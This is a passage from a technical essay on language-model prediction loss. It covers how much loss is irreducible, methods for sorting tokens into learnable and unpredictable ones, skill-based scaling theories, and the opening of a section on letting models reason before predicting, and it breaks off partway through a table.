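GPT-2 small predicted web text about as well as people or better, but people wrote far more coherent text and reasoned better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign probability to all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. This fits Christiano's view that reaching a low loss on text is much easier than matching human abilities.

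The result also settles one small part of the dispute over Yudkowsky's post. Pretraining pushed some models' loss below the human level, but this did not give them anything like superhuman reasoning.

Much of the models' advantage seems to come from memory. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, base this on how long people take to read each word. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so a good model of human prediction should have a higher loss on those words. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Among the stronger models since then, the relationship has reversed, because they have a low loss on many words that slow readers down.

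Few readers can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but a model trained on trillions of words usually can. A child may have experienced at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, compared with up to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The mismatch between models and readers on proper names grows with model size, though Oh and Linzen call the evidence that long-term memory causes it preliminary and correlational. Models also have nearly perfect recall of the text in front of them. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predict them much less accurately. In most studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions more like a reader's.

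Language models do not always predict people's word choices well. Nobody can measure how often writers would choose each possible continuation of a long document, but researchers can ask many people to continue a short sentence. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human completions, to test Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models generally matched the human answers better, but even the best assigned a probability of only about 25 percent to a word that three quarters of people chose. If the human answers are the true distribution, the mismatch on that word alone adds at least about 0.8 bits of reducible loss.

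Someone continuing an isolated sentence in an experiment may not choose the words a web author would have written, and the models had learned from web text, books and other documents. The models tested are also small by current standards. Still, the ability they lack is knowing what most people would say, which is the opposite of superhuman inference.

Every loss in this section, human or machine, is only an upper bound on the entropy, and we can't tell from the loss alone which ability would lower it. If a new model cut the loss on web text from 0.48 to 0.47 bits per character, it might have remembered more names, judged writers' styles better or made more difficult inferences.

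## Sorting individual tokens into learnable and unpredictable

An average loss doesn't show which tokens it comes from. Two models could both average 1.4 nats per token, one because it is a little unsure of every token, the other because it predicts most tokens almost perfectly and fails badly on the rest. Several research groups have therefore examined the loss token by token, hoping to separate the tokens a better model would predict from those no model could.

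### Four kinds of loss curve

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint and measured its loss on the same set of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how far the line rose or fell over the run.

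| Group | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Already low | Line moved by 0.2 or less, last loss at or below the average | 51% |
| Falling | Line fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rising | Line rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Persistently high | Line moved by 0.2 or less, last loss above the average | 11% |

Lin and colleagues regard the 51 percent as tokens the model had already learned and suggest that the 11 percent are probably unpredictable by nature. The sorting rule is too crude to establish either claim. If the average loss were 2 nats, a token with a steady loss of 1.5 nats would count as "already low", although the model gives it a probability of only 22 percent. A token whose loss fell from 5.00 to 4.85 would count as persistently high.

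The run was also short. It used 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 15-trillion-token corpus in the earlier illustrations, and the model was small even for 2024. A token that this model would have learned from a hundred times more text, or that only a much larger model could learn, would have the same flat, high loss curve as a coin toss result. The 11 percent therefore includes both unpredictable tokens and tokens that were too hard for TinyLlama to learn in this run.

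### Training on some tokens and skipping others

Lin and colleagues used these observations to design a training method, which they call selective language modelling. They first trained a reference model, starting from the same TinyLlama weights, on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, partly machine-written and partly curated by people. Then, for every token in the web corpus, they calculated

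excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4 nats on three different tokens, and the reference model has losses of 1, 3.9 and 4.2. The excess losses are 3, 0.1 and −0.2. Only the first token appears to be one that a model of this size can predict much better after training on good data. In each batch, the method trains on the 60 percent of tokens with the highest excess loss. The other 40 percent stay in the input as context, but their losses don't contribute to the gradient.

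The model trained this way averaged 38.1 percent on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 percent for one that continued training on every token. On one of the tests, a set of grade-school word problems, the score rose from 6.4 to 29.8 percent. The same method, with 70 percent of tokens kept, raised the average of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral from 55.8 to 66.2 percent. That is close to the 68.4 percent of DeepSeekMath, a model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens of mathematics, about 50 times as many as the method selected.

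Most of the gain seems to come from the reference model's training data. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, and kept only tokens on which the reference model had fairly low loss and entropy, the average on six of the tests rose only from 21.5 to 24.8 percent. When the reference model is trained on the curated data, the method favours tokens that resemble good worked mathematics, which is what the tests contain. The loss on the skipped tokens rose considerably.

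A token that both models find equally hard has an excess loss near zero, whether it is a lottery number or the answer to a puzzle neither can solve. Selective training drops both kinds, so it removes any pressure that very hard tokens might exert. Higher scores on school mathematics are evidence that a small model learns the subject faster without those tokens, but not that the tokens are noise. Lin and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens, and they note that a very large model might learn on its own to concentrate on the useful parts of its data.

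Later work supports this caution, because nearly the opposite rule also helps. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses no reference model. It discards the text sequences with the lowest average scores, then trains on the highest-scoring tokens in the remaining ones. The score is either the model's loss on the token or the entropy of its prediction, so the method keeps the tokens that Lin and colleagues' entropy rule discards. In pretraining GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, it reached a given loss with less computation than ordinary training, and its loss on held-out text was as low or lower. The results don't conflict, because Lin and colleagues measured test scores in mathematics, while *ESLM* measured loss on general text. But if training improves both when it skips the uncertain tokens and when it concentrates on them, we can't use the improvement to identify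 which uncertain tokens are random.

*ssToken* (2025), which presents a method for choosing tokens during fine-tuning, starts from the same excess-loss score and describes a large value as a sign that the model can still improve a lot on the token. A small value is harder to interpret because it depends on the reference model. When Lin and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model to choose tokens for the larger Llama-2-7B, the average test score rose only from 43.5 to 44.4 percent.

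### Comparing a small model with a large one

A more direct approach is to test whether a better model can predict the tokens on which a weaker one is uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between learnable and unpredictable tokens with two prompts about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", any model should spread its probability, because a writer could go on in many ways. The two predictions may have the same entropy.

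Ahdritz and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorised them. They picked tokens where the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among four to eight equally likely words. If the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, they labelled the token knowable. If it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, they labelled the token unpredictable. They set aside the cases in between.

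They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone. Given one token of each kind, the classifier scored the knowable one higher 93 percent of the time. A rule based on the small model's entropy was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia still ranked such pairs correctly 79 percent of the time on computer code. Its accuracy on Wikipedia fell from 85 to about 75 percent when the researchers added back the in-between tokens. So the small model's activations contain information about which of its uncertain predictions a better model could improve, even where its output probabilities don't.

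Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need a larger model. They added each of the small model's most likely next tokens to the prompt, then put the completed text before a second copy of the prompt. If the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, it should tend to copy the answer it has just read. If it is uncertain because many continuations are reasonable, seeing one of them should change its prediction much less. The test ranked pairs correctly about 70 percent of the time with LLaMA models but did no better than chance with Pythia models.

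The comparison is limited as a way to study superhuman inference because it relies on the large model's predictions to determine which tokens are learnable. Ahdritz and colleagues describe their "unpredictable" class as a catch-all that includes both inherently unpredictable tokens and tokens that neither model knows enough to predict. Tokens that could be inferred, but not by any existing model, therefore end up in the same class as free choices of wording. The comparison between retrained models described earlier has the same weakness, since copies of a model can share an error.

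The classifier doesn't solve this problem, because training it requires examples of tokens that are hard but knowable, and no model can supply them for the tokens in question. A frontier model's activations might mark some of its uncertain predictions as ones that better inference could improve, but nobody could confirm this without a way to find the answers.

The method can also err in the other direction, because a large model that has memorised a passage will predict with certainty even tokens that were arbitrary when someone wrote them, and the method will label those tokens knowable. That is why Ahdritz and colleagues insisted on new articles. They also point out that larger models find regularities in text that looks random to a human reader, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. The unpredictable class should therefore shrink as the large model improves, and its current size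 is only an upper limit on the randomness in the text.

### A model that has already seen the answer

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, estimate each token's entropy with a model that has more information than an ordinary language model. They start from the premise that pretraining gives a model two hard tasks at once, predicting the token and estimating how predictable it is. They add an encoder, a second network that reads the entire passage, including the tokens still to come, and compresses it into 64 numbers. A decoder then predicts each token from the preceding tokens and those 64 numbers.

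The numbers contain hints about the answers, so their size in bits has to count as part of the loss. At 8 bits each, 64 numbers take up 512 bits, which adds 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) per token over a passage of 1,024 tokens.

The encoder's hints affect every prediction, so the decoder's loss on a single token no longer measures how hard that token was. Badger and Neligeorge instead measure the total loss on a passage with its last token and subtract the total loss without it. The 64 numbers take up the same space both times, so they cancel. If a passage has a total loss of 2,503 nats with its final word and 2,500 without it, the estimate for that word is 3 nats. The method is slow because every token needs its own run of the model, and the estimates are poor for roughly the first 100 tokens of a passage.

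The result they call an entropy is the loss on the word that occurred. A high estimate may therefore mean that many words could have fit, that the word was an unusual choice, or that the estimating model couldn't work it out.

The estimating models were also weak by current standards. After training on 33 billion tokens, one of them had a decoder loss of 2.16 nats per token, compared with 2.52 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount. Adding the 0.35 nats for the compressed numbers brings its total to 2.51, almost the same as the ordinary model's loss. Both are about 0.9 bits per byte, nearly twice the 0.48 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reaches on recent web pages. The texts differ, but a bigger model could probably remove much of the loss that these estimates count as entropy.

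Estimates for individual tokens are less reliable still. The new method and an ordinary model had nearly the same average loss, but the estimates from one accounted for only a third of the variation in the estimates from the other. Badger and Neligeorge then trained further networks to reproduce the estimates. A network given the token accounted for 92 percent of the variation, while one that had to produce its estimate before receiving the token accounted for 37 percent, so it is evidently hard in itself to tell in advance which tokens will be predictable.

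### Stopping at the estimated entropy

Badger and Neligeorge argue that a model whose training loss falls below the entropy of its training text must have fitted accidental details of that text, and that its loss on new text will then rise. Based on this idea, they tested a training rule that pushes each token's loss towards the token's estimated entropy, from above or below, instead of always towards zero as ordinary training does.

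The experiment used a model with 75 million parameters, trained for many passes over only about 50 million tokens, so memorisation was certain to be a problem. The lowest loss on held-out text was 3.52 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.36 with the entropy targets. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of the network to discourage memorisation, lowered these to 3.44 and 3.28. The targets therefore reduced the loss by about 0.16 nats with or without dropout.

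This is some evidence that the estimates help identify which tokens to stop optimising. It is unclear how much they help, because the targets come from a model chosen for generalising well, and the trained model may have picked up some of that model's knowledge. Memorisation is also less of a risk in ordinary pretraining, where a model sees far more text and repeats much less of it.

The rule would do harm on a rare hard token. If the estimating model can't make the inference needed to predict the token, its entropy estimate will be high, say 5 nats. A larger model that learned the inference might have a loss of 0.1 nats on the same token, and the rule would then push its loss back up towards 5. Stopping at an estimated entropy is safe only if the estimator is at least as good as the model in training.

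### A results paragraph, token by token

The following invented paragraph shows how these labels would work in practice.

> 240 patients received either the drug or a placebo, 120 in each group. After twelve weeks, 30 patients on the drug had relapsed, compared with 48 on placebo, a relative reduction of 37.5 percent (p = 0.013). The most common side effect was headache.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. For simplicity, each number in the table counts as one token.

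| Token | What the preceding text settles | Who could predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Very little, because the researchers chose it | Nobody, beyond guessing a typical size |
| 120 | Almost everything, since equal groups are usual | Any reader |
| 30 | Part of it, through the drug's likely effect | A specialist could narrow the range |
| compared | Almost nothing, since "versus" or "against" would do | Nobody |
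| 48 | Part of it, through the usual relapse rate | A specialist could narrow the range |
| 37.5 | Everything except the rounding | A reader with a pencil |
| 0.013 | Everything except the choice of test and the rounding | A statistician with a calculator |
| headache | Part of it, since many drugs cause headaches | Most readers, at better than chance |

Superhuman inference is likely to help much only in predicting the number 30. The number 48 depends on how patients fare without the drug, which doctors have usually studied. A predictor that understood the disease and the drug's chemistry better than any pharmacologist might work out that a quarter of patients would relapse, but it still couldn't tell which patients, or exactly how many. With 120 patients and a true relapse rate of 25 percent, chance alone makes the count vary by about five in either direction, and the entropy of the count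 is 4.3 bits. A reader with no idea of the relapse rate, who spread probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 60, would have a loss of 5.9 bits.

Perfect understanding of the drug would therefore reduce the loss by at most 1.6 bits, and a specialist who had read earlier trials would already have part of that reduction. Even for a reader who knows nothing about the drug, more than two thirds of the loss at this token is noise. Larger trials don't change this much, because they make the percentage more predictable but authors then report it to more digits.

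The methods could easily mislabel the number 0.013. A statistician would need a few minutes, a square root and a table of the normal distribution to calculate it. Two LLaMA models would have to produce it in a single pass and would probably both be uncertain, so the comparison by Ahdritz and colleagues would class it as unpredictable, along with "compared". Badger and Neligeorge's method would estimate a high entropy for it. In a training run like TinyLlama's, its loss would probably stay high throughout. Since all three methods would mislabel the result of a calculation that people do routinely, they are no more likely to recognise an inference that nobody can do. They would probably label 37.5 correctly, because a large model has a fair chance of doing the simpler arithmetic.

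### What the hard tokens are, and how many there could be

Lin and colleagues inspected tokens whose losses kept fluctuating. Most came from chaotic text, such as gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. In normal prose, the fluctuating tokens were often conjunctions, word endings and punctuation, where a writer can choose freely. Even a corpus of mathematics contains many tokens that mathematical reasoning can't predict, such as the usernames, joining dates and follower counts surrounding an algebra puzzle in one of their sample forum threads.

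Ahdritz and colleagues describe a different set of tokens, those on which the small model was uncertain and the large one was not. These tended to be dates, people's names and technical vocabulary, which a model predicts better when it knows more facts. Neither group measured how much of the loss comes from each kind of token. Ahdritz and colleagues also built their test sets with equal numbers of knowable and unpredictable tokens, so the proportions can't be used to estimate those in ordinary text.

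None of these studies measured what share of tokens would take superhuman inference to predict, and their methods couldn't have, because each relies on an existing model to decide what is predictable. The published figures do give an upper limit, because the share of tokens that need such inference, multiplied by the average reduction in loss on each, can't exceed the reducible loss. For the strongest base model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, their lowest estimate of irreducible loss leaves 0.074 nats per byte of reducible loss, or roughly 0.3 nats per token. If the inference reduces loss by 5 nats each time, at most about 6 percent of tokens can need it, and the share can be that high only if nothing else is left to learn.

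| Assumed floor, nats per byte | Loss above it, nats per token | Largest possible share of tokens, at 5 nats saved on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.317, the best fit | 0.07 | about 1.4% |
| 0.260, the lowest in the range | 0.3 | about 6% |
| None (all of the loss reducible) | 1.4 | about 28% |

The last row makes no assumption about the floor, since a fitted floor may include loss that could be removed by abilities no model has learned. The smallest share consistent with the data is zero. The earlier illustration's share of one such token in 100,000 is over a thousand times smaller than the tightest of these ceilings, so we can't tell from the measurements whether it is too high or too low.

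A token must have a high loss to allow a saving of 5 nats, but an ability that combines many faint cues would save a little on tokens in every group, including the 51 percent that the model had supposedly already learned. The 11 percent of tokens with persistently high loss therefore shouldn't be used as a ceiling on the possible savings.

A minimum above zero would have to come from tokens whose answers a program can check, like the prime factors and the seven-piece chess endings. Researchers could count how often such answers appear in a corpus after the question with no working in between. They could also give specialists a sample of other high-loss tokens and plenty of time, to identify the ones that people can work out, such as 0.013. The tokens that neither specialists nor programs could predict would remain unsorted, and the two sides of the dispute disagree most about these.

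## The order in which skills are learned and the share left for rare reasoning

Studies of single tokens classify a model's errors at one stage of training, while other researchers study the order in which a model learns to avoid them. If training teaches the most useful skills first, a strong model's remaining errors should increasingly involve rare skills, which may include demanding inference.

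### Skills ranked by use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of the order in which models learn skills. They call each skill a quantum, an indivisible unit that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or does some other basic job. For instance, a model needs addition to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because memorising every sum would be very inefficient. The theory assumes that a model has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law.

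Write p(k) for the share of tokens whose prediction depends on the k-th most common skill. The power law is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) ÷ ζ,

where ζ is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on exactly one skill, and learning the skill lowers the loss on that token by s nats. A model with the first n skills still loses those s nats wherever a token needs a later one, so

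reducible loss = s × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …].

For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, divided by ζ. That area is n^−α ÷ α, which gives

reducible loss ≈ [s ÷ (α × ζ)] × n^−α.

The loss therefore falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill in a jump. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many skills, and the formula matches the size term in the scaling law, A ÷ N^α. Michaud and colleagues also assume that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn. A corpus 16 times larger then lets the model learn skills 16 times rarer, and the loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a size exponent of 0.34, which would imply a data exponent of 0.25, and their fitted data exponent was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues judged the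 exponents from many other studies too messy to support or contradict the theory.

### How little each later skill saves

The table below uses α = 1/3, which is close to that fitted size exponent. It assumes that every skill lowers the loss by 5 nats on each token that needs it, as the rare inference did in the earlier illustration.

| Skills learned | Frequency of the next skill | Saving from the next skill, nats per token | Reducible loss left, nats per token |
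|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One token in 36,000 | 0.00014 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | One in 580,000 | 0.0000087 | 0.21 |
| 64,000 | One in 9.2 million | 0.00000054 | 0.10 |
| 512,000 | One in 150 million | 0.000000034 | 0.05 |

To halve its reducible loss, a model must have eight times as many skills, and the newest skill is then 16 times rarer than the newest one before the halving. An inference that comes up at one token in 100,000 is about the 2,150th skill learned. A model with a reducible loss of 0.16 nats would have nearly 18,000 skills, so it would have learned that inference long before. An inference that comes up at one token in 100 million is about the 380,000th, and the model would learn it only once its reducible loss had fallen below 0.06 nats.

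Skills rarer than one token in 100 million together account for about 0.057 nats per token. That is 14 percent of the reducible loss that remains after a model has learned 1,000 skills, and 55 percent after it has learned 64,000. If difficult inferences are this rare, they make up a growing share of what the model has left to learn.

Rare reasoning skills account for 0.057 nats at every stage, and their share of the remaining loss rises only because the model has finished learning the other skills. The gradient toward them doesn't get larger, and the unpredictable choices in the text add as much noise as before. Competition inside the network may change, though, since Huang and colleagues found that larger models overwrite rare skills less.

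The theory also ranks skills by frequency alone. It assumes that every skill gives the same reduction in loss and needs the same number of parameters and examples, so it ignores difficulty. In practice, a model would learn a skill as hard to find as the parity of ten hidden bits much later than its frequency suggests, or never.

### The test on real models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 tasks, in each of which the network had to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. The task frequencies followed a power law. A small network learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Rarity slowed learning a little less than expected, with a task 1,000 times rarer taking about 270 times as long to learn.

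"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The total loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit it. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share increased with model size. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

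To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, reasoning that such tokens probably rely on the same part of the network. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence, such as the next item in a numbered list. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.083. They measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more.

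This is weak support. When they applied the method to their parity tasks, where they knew the slope was −1.4, they measured −1.1. The expected slope also depends on how one treats the floor. The derivation concerns the loss above the floor, but the exponent of 0.083 comes from the total loss. An exponent of 0.34, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues got from a fit that includes a floor, would give an expected slope of −1.34, which fits the measurement at least as well. To halve its reducible loss, a model would need about 8 times as many skills if the exponent is 0.34, and about 4,200 times as many if it is 0.083.

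The groups also come only from tokens that a very small model already predicts well, so they are evidence about common skills but not about the rare ones, which would include any superhuman inference.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. On most real tokens, they saw the loss improve at several model sizes, whereas the simple theory predicts a single drop. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to networks that learn many skills gradually and in parallel, which fits this result better. In that account, the scaling exponent depends on skill frequencies under some conditions and on how closely the network can approximate the data distribution under others. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't by itself show that models learn skills in a ranked order.

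### When single tokens improve

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of stepwise learning so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained models on an industrial corpus of Chinese and English text that included mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code. Across more than 110 training runs, they tracked the loss on individual held-out tokens while increasing one quantity at a time.

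| What increased | Model size | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion | One main run |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 billion to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion | 60 |

To each token's losses they fitted an S-shaped curve,

loss at step t = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))],

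where σ rises from 0 to 1. The loss stays on a plateau, falls around step τ and settles on a lower plateau. The number λ sets how abrupt the fall is, and Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time.

Once the loss curves were lined up by learning time, their drops had nearly the same shape early and late in training. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens improving early and fewer and fewer later. Combining this distribution with one average drop reproduced how fast the total loss declined with training steps, data and model size. In smaller models with 19 million parameters, trained on various mixtures of text with two tokenizers, the reconstruction accounted for at least 95.5 percent of the variation.

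The match is partly built in, because the learning times are estimated from the same losses whose average they reproduce. An S-curve fitted to a slow, noisy decline also has a midpoint, so a midpoint doesn't show that the token improved in a step. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports a rather different pattern in OLMo-2 models trained on several amounts of data. Losses on individual tokens were noisy and had no obvious common shape, and a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth law for the whole loss appeared only after averaging over many tokens.

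Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the steps are more than noise. In three runs with different random starting points, their example tokens improved at similar times and along similar curves. Michaud and colleagues didn't have repeated runs and warned that the sudden drops they saw might be noise. The similarity between Wang's runs shows that the timing depends on the token, but it doesn't show that the change is a jump.

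The median fall in loss was about 0.8, which in nats means that the probability of the right token rose by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 10 to 23 percent. Learning a token in this sense usually means predicting it somewhat better. It rarely means going from a guess to near certainty, as happens in the illustration where a rare inference saves 5 nats.

Wang and colleagues distinguish tokens that the model learns early, late or never, but they don't report what share of tokens in real text it never learns. That share would include both noise and inferences too hard for the model.

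### Which tokens come late

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compared average learning times across kinds of text. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, then question answering and explicit reasoning, and finally code. Frequent tokens were learned earlier than rare ones.

The researchers also measured how much context each token needs, defined as the shortest stretch of preceding text that recovers 90 percent of full-context performance. Tokens that needed more context were learned later, and this trend continued past 256 tokens of context.

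This is some evidence that training reaches reasoning-heavy text late, as the theory of ranked skills predicts if reasoning is rare. But the averages include every token in a reasoning text, and most of those are probably ordinary words. Wang and colleagues also looked at kind of text, frequency and context length one at a time, so reasoning text may come late because its inferences are hard, because its vocabulary is rare or because the relevant information is much earlier in the text. When the model did improve on reasoning tokens, the median fall in loss was almost the same as for tokens in general, so these tokens don't offer unusually large reductions to make up for being learned late.

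The role of context has a theory of its own. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which appeared in February 2026, calculates how fast the loss falls with more data from two properties of the text. The theory has four steps:

1. A model can use a relationship between two tokens n places apart only if the training data reveal it. In a corpus of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent relationships with a strength of about 1 ÷ √P.
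2. The strength of real relationships falls with distance as n^−β. They stand out from chance up to a distance of about P^(1/2β), which is the longest context the model can use.
3. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, exceeds its limiting value by an amount that falls as n^−γ.
4. Putting the usable distance into that expression, the reducible loss falls as P^−γ/(2β).

The researchers measured β by counting pairs of tokens and estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The estimates of γ were consistent across different kinds of model.

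| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to halve the reducible loss | Data needed for ten times the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, machine-written children's stories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | About 40 times as much | About 60 times as much |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | About 140 times as much | About 75 times as much |

The losses of small models trained on each corpus fell at close to the predicted rates, with no further constants to adjust. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is available. The researchers checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the loss settled faster than the overall loss fell. But their data allowed usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for corpora of trillions of tokens. They also fitted γ to the loss without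 subtracting a floor, so the agreement is weak evidence about how much of the loss is irreducible.

If the theory extends to larger models, predictions that depend on distant text improve last. Based on the TinyStories figures, making the usable context 100 times longer takes about 3,300 times as much data. Distance alone would therefore make a model very late to learn to connect a remark on page 3 of a report to a figure on page 40, even if the inference is easy for a reader who notices both.

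The theory is about pairs of tokens, and some inferences can't be detected from pairs alone. Suppose a defendant is guilty only if exactly one of two witnesses lied, and each witness lies half the time. Knowing whether one witness lied doesn't change the odds of guilt, but knowing about both establishes guilt or innocence. Counting pairs would therefore never reveal the connection, even in an unlimited corpus. The researchers suggest that their result may point to a limit on what language models can learn from a given amount of data. They add that the limit isn't universal, because another type of network does better than the theory allows on some artificial data.

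### Changing the mix of training text

A developer can change the order of learning that the corpus imposes. In the theory of ranked skills with α = 1/3, making the skill at rank 380,000 ten times more common moves it to about rank 68,000. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on real text.

Researchers trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They scored each passage by the fraction of its tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring passages and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The loss on ordinary held-out text fell 11 percent faster than with the original mix. The new mix had a higher fitted loss floor, so the favoured passages were probably less predictable in the long run, but the model learned more from them at that stage.

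In a follow-up, the researchers predicted how much each passage's loss still had to fall and kept adjusting the mix during training. The model reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained on the original mix. Both experiments used small models, and the second used only 5 billion tokens.

The method favours text that the model is about to learn, which is not necessarily the hardest text. Wang and colleagues studied this with artificial arithmetic problems, in which the model computed a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. They paused training at three points, moved 10 percentage points of the training mix to problems with a particular learning time, and resumed. Extra problems helped most when their learning times were close to the current step. Problems with much later learning times made little difference and sometimes slowed training. With the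 best-placed problems, training reached its target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain at the latest restart. Real passages mix tokens learned at many stages, which may be why the gain on real text was so much smaller.

Another experiment bears on the claim that very hard tokens exert training pressure. The researchers took problems that the model had not learned by the end of an earlier run, gave them random wrong answers, and made them 5 percent of the training mix. Over the next 10,000 steps, the loss was almost identical to that of a run with the right answers. While the problems were too hard for the model, the right answers taught it no more than the random ones did.

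The result covers only 10,000 steps of training on one artificial task. That may be too few steps to reveal learning, because a model may learn for a long time before its loss falls, as in the parity experiments by Barak and colleagues. The researchers kept the unlearned problems in their later training mixes because a different mix might make some of them learnable earlier.

Data selection can raise the share of reasoning-heavy text, and the evidence suggests that the best time to do this is when the model has nearly learned the reasoning involved. Like the selection rule in *RHO-1*, this approach skips tokens that are still too hard for the model. The developer also has to find suitable text. More worked mathematics is available, but to teach an inference that no one has made, the developer would have to recognise passages whose outcome happens to depend on that inference.

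### One rare skill or many common ones

A demanding inference might be a combination of common skills, in which case ordinary text would train most of it. So far, each such inference has been treated as a separate skill with its own frequency.

Suppose an inference takes 20 steps, each of a common kind, and the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right 12 percent of the time. If training on ordinary text raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent, the whole chain succeeds 82 percent of the time. The loss on the final token falls from about 2.1 nats to 0.2, even if the corpus contains no example of that chain. The pressure toward the ability would then be much greater than one would estimate from the rarity of the final token.

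Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at more than one model size, which they took as a sign that several skills contribute to each prediction. They also concede that it may be more realistic to arrange skills by how they depend on one another than by frequency alone. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for learning times, in which a model predicts a token well only after it has learned every pattern the token requires.

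The arithmetic problems provide a cleaner test because the researchers could set difficulty and frequency separately. In one training set, chains of every length from 1 to 10 were equally common, but the model still learned them from shortest to longest. Frequency alone can't explain this order. One possible explanation is that longer chains build on skills the model learns from shorter ones, since every chain uses the same three operations.

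The same experiment suggests that combining skills takes training of its own. After the model had mastered the three operations, each operation added to a chain took further training, and the longest chains remained much harder throughout. Both training mixes included short chains, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning them helped the model learn the long ones or merely came first.

Other evidence suggests that some inferences are separate skills. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on a minority of real tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if predicting them depended on a single skill. The model Tsilivis and colleagues trained on parities is a clearer case, because it learned every step but never combined the steps into a direct answer.

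Demanding inference probably lies between these descriptions. Common text teaches its parts, but combining more of them at once takes extra training, and there may be too few rare tokens to provide it. The tasks in the parity and arithmetic experiments were hard partly because the model had to answer immediately. The arithmetic model had to carry out up to ten operations in eight layers and could not write down intermediate results.

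## Letting models reason before they predict the next token

Unlike the arithmetic model, the language models in several research groups' experiments could write out their reasoning before predicting the next piece of ordinary text. They were rewarded when the reasoning improved the prediction. These experiments come closest to measuring how much reasoning can reduce the loss.

### Scoring a thought

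The training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a position in a document and hide everything after it.
2. Have the model write several separate passages of reasoning, called thoughts, from the text so far.
3. Have the model predict the hidden token after each thought, and score the prediction.
4. Change the weights to make the better-scoring thoughts more probable.

The most direct score is the loss that the thought saves:

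reward = log p(token | context, thought) − log p(token | context).

Suppose a model answering without reasoning first assigns a probability of 1 percent to "0.013", the p-value in the invented results paragraph. It then writes four thoughts. These figures are invented.

| What the thought does | Probability of "0.013" | Reward, nats | Reward minus the average |
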